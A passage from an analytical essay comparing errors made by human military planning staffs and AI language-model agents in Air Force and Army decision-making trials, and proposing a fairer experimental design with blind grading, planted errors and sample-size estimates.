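The Air Force followed with a larger experiment, MASH, in May 2026 and another DASH in July. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends from MASH again showed faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way.

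### How human and agent errors may differ

People in DASH-3 forgot what they had read. A language model can have the whole packet in its context and still leave out a point, or make up a control measure, as the tools did at Fort Polk. People and models share other weaknesses. The intelligence students held on to their first prediction, much as the models in WARBENCH picked one of two contradictory reports and followed it.

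DASH-2 suggests how strongly errors may be correlated when headquarters use the same software. A single adjustment would have raised one algorithm's validity from 70% to more than 90%, so at least two-thirds of its invalid recommendations had a common cause. An enemy could exploit this, since a decoy that works on one copy will probably work on the others. Human staffs share doctrine and schools, but their members and habits differ, so their errors may be less correlated.

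Correlated errors are also easier to fix. One update can correct every copy of the software, whereas the Army has to retrain each staff, and do it again as officers move on. That may be one reason observers still report failings that were present in the 1980s.

Gaps in a human staff's analysis are sometimes easier to see than gaps in an agent's. In one exercise that Fallesen describes, a briefer told the commander that a corps would run out of tank ammunition in a day and a half, then moved on to the next point. The commander asked which units would run out and how to resupply them, and nobody knew. He could tell from this that his staff had not done the analysis. A language model would probably have given him a fluent answer whether or not the answer had a sound basis.

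The *War on the Rocks* article makes the related point that as models improve, their more coherent output can hide a weak assumption. Polished slides from human staffs can hide one too. Nobody has shown that officers catch a smaller share of agents' errors than of each other's, so a comparison should measure this directly.

### A fair test

The test should compare staffs without agents, staffs with agents, and agents alone. The second group matters most because it is closest to what the 101st Airborne's brigade did. Frost predicts that teams of people and machines will outperform either alone, but participants in CAE's trial investigated fewer threats with an assistant than without one.

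| Feature | DASH-3 | A fairer test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The best tool's developers prepared the data | Everyone gets the same raw packet, and preparation counts as planning time |
| Time | About 19 minutes for people, under one minute for tools | Everyone has the same deadline and can use spare time for checks |
| People | Many worked outside their specialty | Trained staffs work on both familiar and unfamiliar problems |
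| Results reported | The best tool and typical human performance | Every staff and every tool, all chosen in advance |
| Grading | Share of viable COAs, with no full method published | Blind grading, with severity weights fixed beforehand |
| Scope | One step of 13 | The whole process, from the division's order to later changes |

For the bridge, each group would receive the division's order, the old survey of the ford and the drone crew's report, then have 12 hours to issue a complete order. Halfway through, the organizers would move the deadline from 6:00 to 5:00. Afterward they would send two changes that require fragmentary orders. Each group would submit only one plan, because a commander can issue only one.

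The organizers should record drafts as well as the final order. If agents make six errors and officers remove five, while a staff without agents makes three and removes one, the first group's final order has fewer errors even though its draft had more. The organizers could also plant a few errors in the packet to see which group questions its sources. They should also count the person-hours officers spend correcting agents' work.

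Blind grading requires all the orders to have the same format, and an editor may need to remove stylistic clues, as CADET's researchers did when they disguised its matrices. Several planners should grade each order, since the planners in MA-Bench often disagreed. Software can check times, distances and references. The graders should judge the order itself, not whether the staff followed every step of the MDMP, and should report critical errors separately from the total score. Playing out the orders against a live opponent in a simulation would also show whether the plans still work when the enemy adapts.

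The number of orders needed depends on what the test measures. Suppose 40% of orders from staffs without agents contain a critical error, compared with 20% from staffs with agents. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 80 orders from each group, which is impractical for a 12-hour exercise. If the test counts errors of any kind, and staffs average six per order without agents and three with them, about eight orders from each group would be enough if errors are independent, or about 24 if clustering triples the variance. Having each staff plan one scenario with agents and another without, in random order, would reduce the effect of differences between staffs.
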